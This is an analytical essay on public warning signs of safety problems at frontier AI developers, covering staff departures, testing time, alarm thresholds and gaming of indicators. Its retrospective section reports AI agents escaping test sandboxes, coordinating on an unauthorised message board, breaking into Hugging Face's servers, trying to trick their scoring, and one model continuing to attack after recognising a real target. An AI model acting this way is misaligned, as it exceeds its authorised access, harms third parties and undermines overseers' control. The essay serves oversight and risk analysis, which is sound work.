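None of these measures would directly reveal a rise in departures. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, which may lead more people to explain publicly why they left, but no company has to report how many safety staff it has or how many have left. The accord's promise of safety teams would help if auditors published the size of those teams each year. Contracts can still keep former staff from giving their reasons for leaving. Anthropic promises in its policy not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop staff from raising safety concerns, while the Future of Life Institute reports that Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement. A year without public complaints is therefore weaker evidence at Meta than at Anthropic that staff have few safety concerns.

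Testing time is a little closer to being disclosed. A report under SB 53 has to describe the role of outside evaluators but could omit how many days they had. From 2028, an Illinois auditor with access to internal records could compare the date testers received the final model with the release date. The public would benefit only if the auditor's report included those dates.

Budgets are still the hardest of the three to see from outside. None of the laws requires developers to disclose what they spend on red teaming, and Anthropic's policy no longer includes the expectation that 5–10% of its employees would work on security. The closest thing to a new figure comes from Constantin, who puts OpenAI's new monitoring at "about 20% of compute overhead", which probably means that the monitored work takes a fifth more computing. If OpenAI defined this figure and reported it every year, outsiders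 could use it to track safety spending.

The table gives the best source for each indicator today and the disclosure that would improve it most.

| Indicator | Best source today | Evidence grade | Missing disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departures from safety teams | Farewell statements for reasons; professional profiles for numbers | 3 for reasons, 5 for numbers | Safety headcount each quarter, with exits, hires and transfers |
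| Testing window | METR's reports, when they include the date of first access | 3 | Dates on which each tester received the first and final versions, and tester-days |
| Red-teaming spending | Computing hours in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 | 2 | Annual spending, including computing, with total research spending for comparison |
| Changes to a safety framework | Successive dated versions | 1 if the law requires publication, otherwise 2 | A marked-up copy and a reason for each change |
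| Late or missing system card | Dates on the release announcement and the card | 2 | Dates of individual tests, and a list of planned tests that staff did not finish |
| Compliance with a framework | The company's own account | 2 | An independent auditor's published findings |

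## Deciding when the signals amount to an alarm

Three possible signals appeared at OpenAI within five days in April 2025. The Financial Times reported that the company had cut testing to days, and OpenAI then released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and revised its safety framework to include a clause about rivals. If all three count as indicators, they meet the Longterm Wiki's alert threshold of three or more in six months. Before raising an alarm, an observer needs to know how much three signals should change the estimated risk and how people should respond.

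### Combining signals with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A 10% chance, for example, is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

odds of failure after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI developers. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of serious failure in a given year, and a signal appears in 60% of years before a failure and 30% of other years. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.3, or 2, so seeing the signal doubles the odds of failure from 1:9 to 2:9. That is a chance of 2 in 11, or about 18%. If the signal doesn't appear, the ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.7, and the chance falls to about 6%.

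The result also depends on the starting estimate. With the same signal, an observer who starts at 1% ends at 2%, and one who starts at 30% ends at 46%. Two people who agree on how informative a resignation is can therefore reach different decisions about whether to raise an alarm.

Three independent signals of this strength multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2, or 8, bringing them to 8 to 9, a chance of about 47%. Signals are independent here if, whether or not a failure is coming, the appearance of one doesn't make the others more likely.

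Signals from a single company often fail that test. Suppose managers bring a launch forward by a month, so they shorten the testing window and cancel a round of red teaming, and the head of testing resigns in protest. If the decision to launch early made the cancellation and the resignation inevitable, they add no evidence beyond the shortened testing window, and the chance of failure stays near 18%.

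Most real cases fall between these extremes. Faster releases may explain all three of OpenAI's signals in April 2025, since the company cited more frequent releases as a reason for revising its framework. If the first signal has a ratio of 2 and the other two have ratios of only 1.2, the chance is about 24%. To avoid double counting, an observer can group signals by the decision that probably produced them and count each group roughly once.

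The evidence grade also affects the calculation, because a report of a signal may be wrong. Suppose the press reports the signal 80% of the time when it has occurred and 10% of the time when it hasn't. The likelihood ratio for the report is then about 1.7 instead of 2, so the chance of failure rises to 16% instead of 18%.

### How often the wiki's rule would give a false alarm

Suppose an observer follows ten independent indicators, and each has a 20% chance of firing in any six months at a developer where nothing is wrong. The chance that three or more fire is one minus the chances of none, one and two:

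1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup> − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8<sup>9</sup> − 45 × 0.2<sup>2</sup> × 0.8<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.32

The rule would therefore flag about 32% of calm developers. If the observer watches five of them, the chance of flagging at least one is 1 − 0.678<sup>5</sup>, or about 86%. That figure would be higher if the observer checked the previous six months after every news story, because each check is another chance to find a cluster of signals.

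A stricter rule gives fewer false alarms but misses more failures. The table assumes that each indicator has a 40% chance of being triggered before a failure, and that 10% of developers are heading for one.

| Indicators required | Calm developers flagged | Chance of flagging at least one of five calm developers | Failures missed | Chance of failure after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 86% | 17% | 22% |
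| 4 | 12% | 47% | 38% | 36% |
| 5 | 3% | 15% | 63% | 55% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 3% | 83% | 74% |

Requiring five indicators instead of three cuts false alarms to about a tenth, but the observer misses nearly two-thirds of failures. Three is a reasonable threshold for sending the company questions, but not for demanding that it stop a launch.

Shared causes weaken the stricter rules most. Suppose a calm developer spends one in five six-month periods preparing to sell shares, and the upheaval gives each indicator a 60% chance of firing. In the other periods the chance is 10%, so the average is still 20%. Five or more indicators now fire in about 17% of all the developer's periods instead of 3%.

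The wiki's rule also counts every indicator equally. Three weak signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, would raise a 10% risk to only 13% but set off the alarm. One strong signal with a ratio of 5, perhaps a head of testing who names the test that managers skipped, would raise the same risk to 36% without setting it off. Adding the logarithms of the likelihood ratios would avoid this problem, although the observer would have to guess the ratios.

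### Key risk indicators in other industries

In risk management, a key risk indicator is a measure with a preset threshold and an agreed response to crossing it. The Institute of Operational Risk's guide *Key Risk Indicators* (2010) gives the example of a company that usually has 50 to 100 open customer complaints a month. Local managers have to act when the number reaches 100. The company also informs divisional managers at 120 and general management at 150.

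Another of its examples is staff turnover, which a company might report to its risk committee above 20% and to its board above 25%. In a safety team of 30, the seventh departure in a year would trigger a report to the committee and the eighth a report to the board. But if 20% turnover is normal and people leave independently of one another, seven or more would leave in about 39% of years. The Institute of Operational Risk advises companies to collect data for at least six months, and preferably a year, before setting a threshold. It also suggests alerts for trends, so that a steady rise from 50 complaints to 80 attracts attention before the count reaches 100. A developer whose testing windows fell from 28 days to 21 and then 15 could set off a similar alert without crossing any fixed threshold.

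The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a more demanding version. Plant operators report their indicators every quarter, and the commission grades each one green, white, yellow or red and publishes most of the results, according to the NRC's *ROP Framework*. The commission used 17 indicators and set the line between green and white at a level that 95% of reactors had historically outperformed, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*. If a plant had an independent 5% chance of crossing each of the 17 lines, it would have at least one white indicator about 58% of the time.

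Such frequent alerts are tolerable because the first response is mild. A single white indicator requires the NRC to take steps such as an extra inspection. The NRC's *Action Matrix* has five levels of response, ranging from management meetings to orders to shut a plant down. For some indicators, the NRC set no yellow or red threshold because it couldn't tie them directly to data on risk. Departures from AI safety teams can't be tied directly to such data either, so by this logic they should lead to questions and inspections but never, on their own, to a shutdown.

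There are too few frontier developers for an observer to copy the 95% line. They could pool five years of quarterly figures from five developers to get 100 readings, but consecutive quarters at one company are hardly independent. A line drawn from past performance also identifies unusual companies rather than dangerous ones. If every developer halved its testing window, the shorter window would soon look normal.

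Even this system missed the hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse. According to Lochbaum's *Rapid Regulator Response* (2016), the commission rated the plant among the country's best performers on the same day in April 2002 that it reported the corrosion had compromised safety more than any event since Three Mile Island. An NRC task force concluded that the commission had not considered all the available information in its assessment.

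Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that inspectors should have recognized the warning signs years earlier and that the commission had miscalculated the risk of letting the plant run in 2001 with suspected leaks, according to CBS News' *Nuke Plant Risk Miscalculated?*. The GAO recommended better ways to spot problems early and guidance on when to shut a plant down, but the commission disagreed with both recommendations. The colour-coded thresholds had not settled what to do about worrying evidence outside the indicators.

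### How far AI developers have adopted them

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposed bringing the method to frontier AI. It pairs each key risk indicator with a key control indicator, which measures how well a safeguard works. If a model's score on a dangerous task crosses a threshold, the safeguard has to meet its own threshold. The developer first decides how much risk is tolerable, for instance no more than a 10% chance per year that a model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. That tolerance and the model's threshold together determine the minimum standard for the safeguard.

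The examples in this proposal measure models and their safeguards, but the same form would also work for organisational signals. A developer could promise that if a model reaches a given capability, outside testers will get at least 100 tester-days with the final version. Campos and colleagues recommend setting thresholds before the final training run so that the work doesn't delay a release. Setting them early also makes it harder for managers to choose a convenient number after seeing the results.

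Developers have adopted only parts of this. Stelling and colleagues found that eight of 12 companies scored 10% or less on numerical risk thresholds, and that many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". No company scored above 10% on numerical standards for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. The best four companies scored 50% on whether they would halt development if their safeguards fell short, and most of the others scored 25% or less. These scores predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite.

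xAI had numerical thresholds in a draft of its framework. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack capabilities, and the final version of the framework, published in August, no longer contained them. Stelling and colleagues don't establish why xAI removed them. Had the draft been binding, the company would have had to respond to the result or explain publicly why the thresholds were wrong.

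Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that developers use a model's capabilities as a stand-in for risk, whereas older industries estimate the likelihood and severity of harm. Some developers stop a release when a model crosses a threshold, while others add more safeguards, so the same alarm can mean different things at different companies. Developers also seldom explain how they combine several risks into one decision. An observer with ten organisational indicators must also decide how to combine them, with much less data than developers have.

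*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes its thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", meant to help researchers and policymakers agree on which dangers to prepare for. That is sensible while nobody has the authority to enforce a threshold, but it leaves out an agreed response to crossing one.

The closest thing in a developer's policy to a key risk indicator for departures, testing windows or red-teaming budgets was Anthropic's former expectation that 5–10% of its employees would work on security. It had a measure and a range, but the policy didn't state what Anthropic would do if the share fell outside that range.

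### Matching the response to the alarm

A response is worth making if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost. Suppose a delay would cost a developer $500 million and halve the chance of a failure that would cost $2.5 billion. The delay is worth making if the chance of failure without it is above 40%. On the earlier figures, three independent signals would justify the delay, but one signal, or three with a shared cause, would not.

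An audit is much cheaper. If it costs $5 million and cuts the chance of the same failure by only a tenth, it is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 2%. At a 10% base rate, the developer should pay for an audit even in a year with no signals, which is a good argument for routine audits.

These answers depend heavily on how bad the failure would be. Someone who expects a loss of $2.5 trillion would support the delay at a 0.04% chance of failure, before any signal had appeared. Much of the disagreement about pausing is therefore about how large the disaster could be, and better indicators won't resolve it. A delay may prevent less harm than the calculation assumes if a less careful rival releases a similar model first.

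| Response | When it fits | Who could act | What to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the company | One credible signal | Reporters, researchers, customers and investors | Testing dates, tester-days, or the reason for a departure |
| Seek a second source | A serious claim from one person, or a vague answer from the company | Reporters and outside evaluators, who can approach current and former staff | Whether someone who saw the events independently gives the same account |
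| Request an audit | Several signals with separate causes, or accounts that conflict | The developer's board, large customers through their contracts, and regulators with the legal power | Whether internal records match what the company has said |
| Call for a delay | Strong evidence that important tests are unfinished and a release is near | Anyone can call for one, but it takes the developer's leaders or a government to impose it | Which tests must finish before the release goes ahead |

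Asking the company is useful even if it refuses to answer. A developer that kept all its tests and used more tester-days can easily say so when a news story reports a shorter testing window. A refusal is therefore worrying, but only mildly, because lawyers and security staff also have innocent reasons to say nothing.

A second source needs to have seen the events independently, like a tester at another organisation who received the model three days before release. Clymer and colleagues suggest that officials interview or survey technical staff at AI companies. This would give governments a more systematic way to look for such sources, and would also reach people who are worried but haven't resigned.

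Outsiders can request an audit but usually can't compel one. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028. An audit prompted by an alarm should address a narrow question, such as how many planned tests were unfinished when managers approved the release. An auditor asked to assess the safety culture in general may take six months, and the developer will probably have released another model by then.

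A delay is the hardest response to obtain. Officials can influence a launch, as when the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, but that request concerned the model's capabilities rather than signs of trouble at the company. Clymer and colleagues argue that governments might need new legal powers to intervene quickly when safety clearly requires it. Without such powers, an outside observer who wants a delay should state exactly what would end it, because a company is more likely to agree to finish two named tests than to stop indefinitely.

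### When an indicator becomes a target

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The Institute of Operational Risk warns that managers may start to manage the indicator instead of the risk. If investors or regulators began to judge AI developers by departures, testing windows and safety budgets, developers could easily improve each of these measures without making any model safer.

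A developer could raise its safety headcount from 30 to 60 by giving 30 content moderators the title of safety specialist. No additional person would be testing for dangerous capabilities, though the title would not be a lie, since moderation does reduce some harms. The change would also lower the reported departure rate. If eight of the original 30 left and none of the moderators did, the rate would be 13% instead of 27%.

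Splitting testing into stages would lengthen the reported testing window in a similar way. A developer could give outsiders an early version eight weeks before release and the near-final one two days before, then announce eight weeks of external testing. If the developer added a dangerous capability in the last month, outsiders would have at most two days to test it.

A company can easily retain its internal critics while ignoring them. It can offer them generous shares that they forfeit if they leave, and invite them to meetings about decisions that managers have already made. Its departure rate would then fall while its safety staff lost influence. Praising the company for its low turnover would reward it for making departures useless as an indicator.

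Tracking several measures of the same thing makes this harder. For testing, an observer could record the calendar window, the tester-days with the final version, and the share of planned tests that staff finished. Splitting the work into stages improves only the calendar window. A divergence between measures that used to move together is a reason to look more closely. The Institute of Operational Risk also suggests an alert for managers who repeatedly let a figure come within 10% of its threshold before pulling it back. A developer that always gave testers 15 days when the minimum was 14 would set off such an alert.

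Random audits make false reporting risky. Suppose an auditor checks a random 20% of releases and always detects a false figure. A developer that misreported five releases would have about a 33% chance (0.8<sup>5</sup>) of escaping detection. The NRC uses inspections to verify the figures that plants report, and generally reserves fines for offences such as wilful misreporting and retaliating against workers who raise safety concerns. AI regulators could sensibly do the same to protect the information that everyone else relies on, since fining companies for bad indicators would encourage them to hide those figures.

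Measures of results are the hardest to fake. An auditor could select ten members of the safety team at random and ask what happened to the last serious objection each raised. The team has some influence if managers changed a release in response to three of the ten. If they changed nothing, the team may be there for show, although the managers may also have been right each time. FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of a jailbreak also measure results, and retitling staff won't affect them. But a developer could train its model against FAR.AI's particular attacks, so the testers need to keep changing their methods.

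Companies may also try to influence the definitions. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a company can game a classification scheme by getting its system placed in a category with fewer obligations. OpenAI already decides which of its releases are "major deployments". An observer should therefore keep a separate definition and continue to apply it when a company changes its own.

### The cost of crying wolf

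Under the wiki's rule, an observer of five calm developers should expect about three false alarms a year. The Institute of Operational Risk warns that if thresholds are too tight, people eventually ignore the alerts. A reporter who has written two stories about an imminent danger that never arrived may not return the observer's third call, even if it concerns a cancelled test and a model due out within days.

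False alarms can also make evidence harder to get. METR's reports depend on access that developers grant voluntarily. If observers treat every disclosed shortcoming as a scandal, a developer may give its evaluators less access or demand stricter confidentiality. Employees may stop speaking to the press if observers exaggerate what they said.

Staying silent can also do harm, as the regulator's experience with Davis-Besse showed. The best compromise is to make weak alarms easy to raise and to describe them accurately. An observer who writes "OpenAI has not explained why testing took 15 days" rather than "OpenAI is heading for a disaster" can defend the claim even if the explanation turns out to be innocent.

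False alarms are also hard to identify afterwards. If a developer responds to an alarm by finishing its tests and fixing a fault, no failure follows, and critics will say that the observer panicked. The Institute of Operational Risk added a section on checking indicators after the event to a later edition of its guidance. For AI developers, a fair check would use audit findings rather than wait for disasters. Suppose auditors follow up ten alarms and find important unfinished tests in four cases. To judge whether the alarms were useful, they also need to examine ten releases that set off no alarm. If they find unfinished tests in four of those too, the alarms did not help the observer identify which releases had unfinished tests.

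## Testing the indicators on the incidents of July 2026

Nobody has yet audited releases with and without alarms in this way, but the events of summer 2026 allow a rougher check. Several developers disclosed that summer that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of hacking ability. The check is whether the signals public beforehand would have distinguished those developers from the rest.

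### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing whether several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents, carrying out long tasks with little human direction, and each was supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to communicate with one another and reach the internet, then broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to look for help with the test. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this.

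The main break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. In its technical report, OpenAI states that agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI linked its models to the intrusion on 20 July and disclosed this the next day. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or products.

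METR investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 joined the attack. Their most common aim was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI says their efforts did not improve their scores. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attackers' log had more than 17,000 recorded events.

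METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI to study only what the agents did in connection with the attack. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response, so the public explanation of why the company didn't stop the agents sooner is mostly grade 2 evidence.

### One testing company, four developers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. These six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest incidents dated from April. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, malicious software that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations,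 and neither had noticed anything.

All six runs involved a test environment from Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for several developers. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. OpenAI (2026) reported a similar incident at Irregular on 4 August. Meta followed a day later, and The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) says Meta's model reportedly altered the other company's internal systems. On 18 September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

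*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to Irregular, the incidents at all four developers had the same cause. As a test of the indicators, they are therefore closer to one event than to four. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler had warned that they did not establish an industry pattern, and Irregular's explanation supports that caution.

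The developers still share some of the blame. One of Sabin's sources said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that either side could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by checking the connections beforehand or watching the tests as they ran. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned whether the company's own containment and monitoring were adequate.

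In a separate incident in July, AISI deliberately gave agents internet access during a test, without telling them exactly how they could use it, and found 19 events in which they went beyond the test's limits. Two involved an OpenAI model and the other 17 involved another developer's. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. OpenAI's account of its model's two actions describes no break-in.

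### The record on 31 March 2026

To avoid hindsight, a fair test has to ignore every signal that became public after the first incident. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, so 31 March 2026 is a reasonable cut-off. This cut-off is based on when the incidents happened rather than when the company disclosed them.

This rule excludes some of the most striking evidence, including the July exits from OpenAI's safety teams. It also excludes the Future of Life Institute's summer grades, which Digital Journal covered on 8 July in *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026). But it allows the 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues, which was already public and in which Anthropic's safety framework scored highest.

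Some evidence of production pressure was also public before the incidents. In February, TechBriefly (2026) reported that OpenAI was losing senior safety and economics staff to rivals. It also described a December 2025 "code red" memo in which Sam Altman called for improvements to ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) had reported that critics faulted Meta for a model card about as short as Google's.

| Developer | Departures | Testing time | Spending | Policies and safety reports | Known break-in during tests |
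|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 14 of 30 AGI safety staff in 2024; Mission Alignment disbanded in 2026 | Days for some testers, by anonymous accounts; 7 to 28 days for METR in 2025 | Superalignment reportedly got far less computing than promised | Clause about rivals; no safety report for GPT-4.1 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Sharma; Scandinaro, who joined OpenAI | Not known | Dropped its expectation that 5–10% of staff would work on security | Dropped its unconditional promise to pause | Yes |
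| Google DeepMind | Not known | AISI got Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release | Not known | Gemini 2.5 Pro's card came 22 days late | Yes |
| Meta | Not known | Not known | Not known | Brief card for Llama 4 | Yes |
| xAI | Not known | Not known | Not known | Grok 4's card came 42 days late; numerical thresholds removed | None known |

Nine of the 20 cells about signals are "not known", mostly for companies that reporters cover less closely. A "not known" under departures doesn't mean that a safety team was stable.

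An observer who had only this record in March would probably have worried most about OpenAI and xAI and least about Anthropic. Yet Anthropic's models broke into three organisations, as many as Google's, while xAI has no known incident of this kind. Someone testing the indicators on 31 July would have found incidents only at OpenAI, which had the most visible departures, and Anthropic, which had the best framework score. Google and Meta would have appeared to have none, although Google's incidents had happened in May and Irregular had already told the developers concerned.

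The indicators do better if only the worst incident counts. OpenAI had the most visible departures, and the attack on Hugging Face was far larger than anything the other developers reported. But even if the worst incident had been equally likely at each of the five developers, there would have been a one-in-five chance of it happening at OpenAI. OpenAI also gets more press attention than most of its rivals, which makes its departures more visible whether or not they are more common.

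### Whether OpenAI's reorganisation became public first

At 9:07 pm on 10 July, during the attack, *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) broke the news that OpenAI was merging its safety and research teams. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents had reached the internet on 8 July and taken control of an application on another cloud platform on 9 July. They broke into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July.

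The reorganisation therefore became public shortly before the break-in at Hugging Face, but after agents had broken into someone else's system. An observer who chose the cut-off after seeing these dates could include or exclude the story at will.

Johannes Heidecke's departure would have been of little use as a warning in any case. The Longterm Wiki gives a lead time of two years or more for such signals. News of his departure came on a Friday night, weeks after the agents had first reached the internet and only hours before the break-in, which was too little time to arrange an audit.

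Heidecke's exit was at least relevant to what went wrong, because his work had covered OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, as Stan notes, and the agents escaped during such a test. The week he told staff he was leaving, OpenAI was dealing with damage the agents had done to its research systems. The change of leadership may have been a contributing cause if it distracted the people handling the problem, but there is no public evidence that it did.

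### Why the developer with the best score had incidents too

One explanation is that the indicators cannot distinguish safer developers from more dangerous ones. The Irregular incidents fit this explanation well, because a faulty connection at a supplier exposes every customer that uses it, regardless of what share of that customer's safety staff left in the past year.

A developer that tests less may also look safer because it finds fewer incidents, although less testing is supposed to indicate higher risk. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs. At that rate, a developer with a tenth as many runs would expect 0.3 incidents and have about a 74% chance of finding none. The design of a test also matters. The test that led to the Hugging Face attack had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message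 board.

Another possibility is that more capable models carry more risk. The attack on Hugging Face supports this, because the agents had to discover several previously unknown weaknesses. According to Greenblatt, GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, and the internal model for nearly all the rest. Both models came from OpenAI, with the same managers, deadlines and staff turnover, so those things can't explain the difference. Greater capability may not explain it either, because OpenAI trained the internal model while agents were already using an unauthorised message board, and the model may have learned the habit there.

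Capability explains the other incidents less well. Anthropic's models used basic techniques against weak passwords and similar faults. The oldest of the three models kept attacking after it identified the target as real, while the newest stopped. Google's model also stopped once it identified the companies it had reached as real, according to Sabin. Anthropic warns that its three cases were not a controlled comparison, but they suggest that a newer model can be safer in some respects.

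The third explanation is that more open companies report more incidents. Anthropic found its incidents by searching for them, and the victims might never have known otherwise. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about the similar case two days later. If the break-in at Hugging Face had gone unnoticed, the public might not have heard of any of the others. But openness doesn't explain why the public knows about the Hugging Face attack, because Hugging Face detected and announced it first.

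xAI is the hardest case to interpret. It does not appear to have published a review like Anthropic's. SpaceX, which owns it, missed a New York City Council hearing on AI safety on 5 October that the other four companies attended. Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026) reports that it agreed to appear on 16 October after the council said it would go to court. More may emerge from a lawsuit over the departure of a former employee named Kim, which could produce internal documents about safety testing of xAI's Grok models, according to SendTech Times.

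xAI did have a different kind of failure that July. OECD's *xAI Grok Build AI Tool Uploaded Entire Private Repositories and Secrets* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, records that a coding tool had copied users' private code to cloud storage without their consent. xAI disabled the feature. If that counts as an incident, all five developers had one, and there is no incident-free company left to compare them with.

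The Irregular cases are best explained by a shared supplier and by who looked for such incidents, and the Hugging Face attack by persistent models that nobody was watching closely enough. Both give little support for ranking developers by safety departures, testing windows or red-teaming budgets.

### Warnings inside the company

OpenAI's internal warnings were better than any indicator visible from outside. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in the hacking test. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a shared research service, responders found that somebody or something had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI made repairs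 and restarted the tests on 7 July.

According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July problem didn't realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. This resembles what Barkett and colleagues call structural secrecy. They cite the July attack as evidence that their concern about dangerous models passing their tests is no longer hypothetical. Their broader argument, that a company can follow its safety procedures and still fail, fits the incident even better, because testing for dangerous capabilities was itself a safety procedure, and OpenAI had switched off some protections to get an accurate result.

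OpenAI already had software that read agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It covered many of the company's largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In October METR reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents.

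Departures could have revealed such gaps only if someone who knew about them had left and said so. None of the main public farewells before April mentioned any, and David Robinson's complaint about rushed launches came only in October.

Testing time could not have revealed the incidents, since OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the attack. A spending figure might even have reassured observers, because OpenAI says it had invested substantially in monitoring. Observers needed to know what share of internal agent activity the monitors covered, but no law or company policy made that figure public.

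A careful reader of OpenAI's 2025 framework might have come closer to anticipating the incidents. The framework required safeguards during development only at the "Critical" level, which suggested that internal work could be less protected. But this rule was almost a year old by March, so it would not have stood out as a change, and it did not indicate when anything might go wrong.

Near misses gave a more direct warning. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reported on 10 April that an Anthropic model had escaped a restricted test environment and emailed a researcher. Its testers had told it to try to escape, but it reached more of the outside world than they had intended. The story appeared three months before the attack on Hugging Face, but Anthropic's own first incident, also in April, may have come before it.

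HSE classes such near misses as lagging indicators at the company where they happen, but Anthropic's near miss could have been an early warning for OpenAI. That warning would not have helped an observer decide which developer to worry about because, according to The Decoder, METR documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

### OpenAI's pauses and California's lawsuit

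The months after the attack provide a second, weaker test. By mid-August Axios had listed four recent departures from safety and ethics posts at OpenAI. In September one of the company's research models again gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

An observer who had raised an alarm over the four departures could claim to have been right within about five weeks, but so could anyone who had ignored them and simply expected July's problem to recur. It is also impossible to tell how many similar lapses other developers had that month and did not disclose.

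The pause was probably evidence of both danger and a working safety process. A model had again got past its restrictions after a summer of repairs, which suggests the repairs were inadequate. But OpenAI did stop the work. In the earlier episode, it didn't begin stopping the tests until almost eight weeks after forbidden internet access was first noticed inside the company.

Counting pauses would therefore be misleading. Suppose two developers each have four such lapses in a year, and one pauses after three of them while the other never pauses. The count would make the first developer look riskier even though its safety process is better. An observer should record what triggered each pause, how long the company took to act, and what it had to prove before restarting.

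OpenAI's August pause in some reinforcement learning was partly a response to the failure in July, so it is a lagging indicator. The pause is stronger evidence of the company's priorities than a policy document because it was expensive. OpenAI reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August and that the work had caused significant costs and delays. By then OpenAI had other reasons to be careful, including the prospect of lawsuits, so the pause doesn't show how the company would behave under less scrutiny.

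The new rules are easier to check than the old ones. Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring of all training and tests in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. By November, it also required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. An auditor with the alert logs could work out how often responders met the 30-minute limit, which would be a leading indicator in HSE's sense.

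California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The lawsuit came four months after the attack, so it can't count as a warning, but the claim of foreseeability is relevant to the indicators. OpenAI has admitted that some early signals should have triggered a faster response. That helps the state's argument about what the company could have foreseen, but it doesn't show that the public could have foreseen anything. If the case brings out internal records, they may show whether deadlines influenced the decision to resume testing on 7 July, which would be the first good evidence on whether production pressure contributed.

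### Hits, misses and false alarms

The Longterm Wiki had published its rule of three signals in six months by December 2025, so the rule is one of the few forecasts that nobody could have adjusted to fit the incidents. Its wording can still be read in more than one way. The table applies a loose reading, which counts single events up to 31 March 2026, and compares it with an invented rule that requires two events in 12 months.

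| Rule | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three events in six months | Hit | Hit | Miss | Miss | Correctly no alarm |
| Two events in 12 months | Hit | Hit | Hit | Miss | False alarm |

OpenAI qualifies under the first rule because its Mission Alignment team ended, Hitzig resigned and Ryan Beiermeister was dismissed. Anthropic qualifies because it had two departures and rewrote its policy. The second rule adds Google, because its model card and AISI's access were both late, and xAI, because its model card was also late and it removed thresholds.

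A stricter reading of the wiki's rule requires three different kinds of signal. That would flag only Anthropic, and only if its dropped staffing figure counts separately from the policy rewrite that removed it. The rule would then be hard to defend, because Anthropic has the best framework score and the rule would miss the Hugging Face attack.

The first rule flagged two developers, and both had incidents. But four of the five developers had incidents, so flagging two at random would have produced the same result 60% of the time. The second rule flagged three of the four developers with incidents and the only one without, giving a likelihood ratio of 0.75 divided by 1, or 0.75. Taken literally, this means an alarm makes an incident slightly less likely. With only one company in the comparison group, the ratio means almost nothing, and it would change completely if xAI disclosed an incident.

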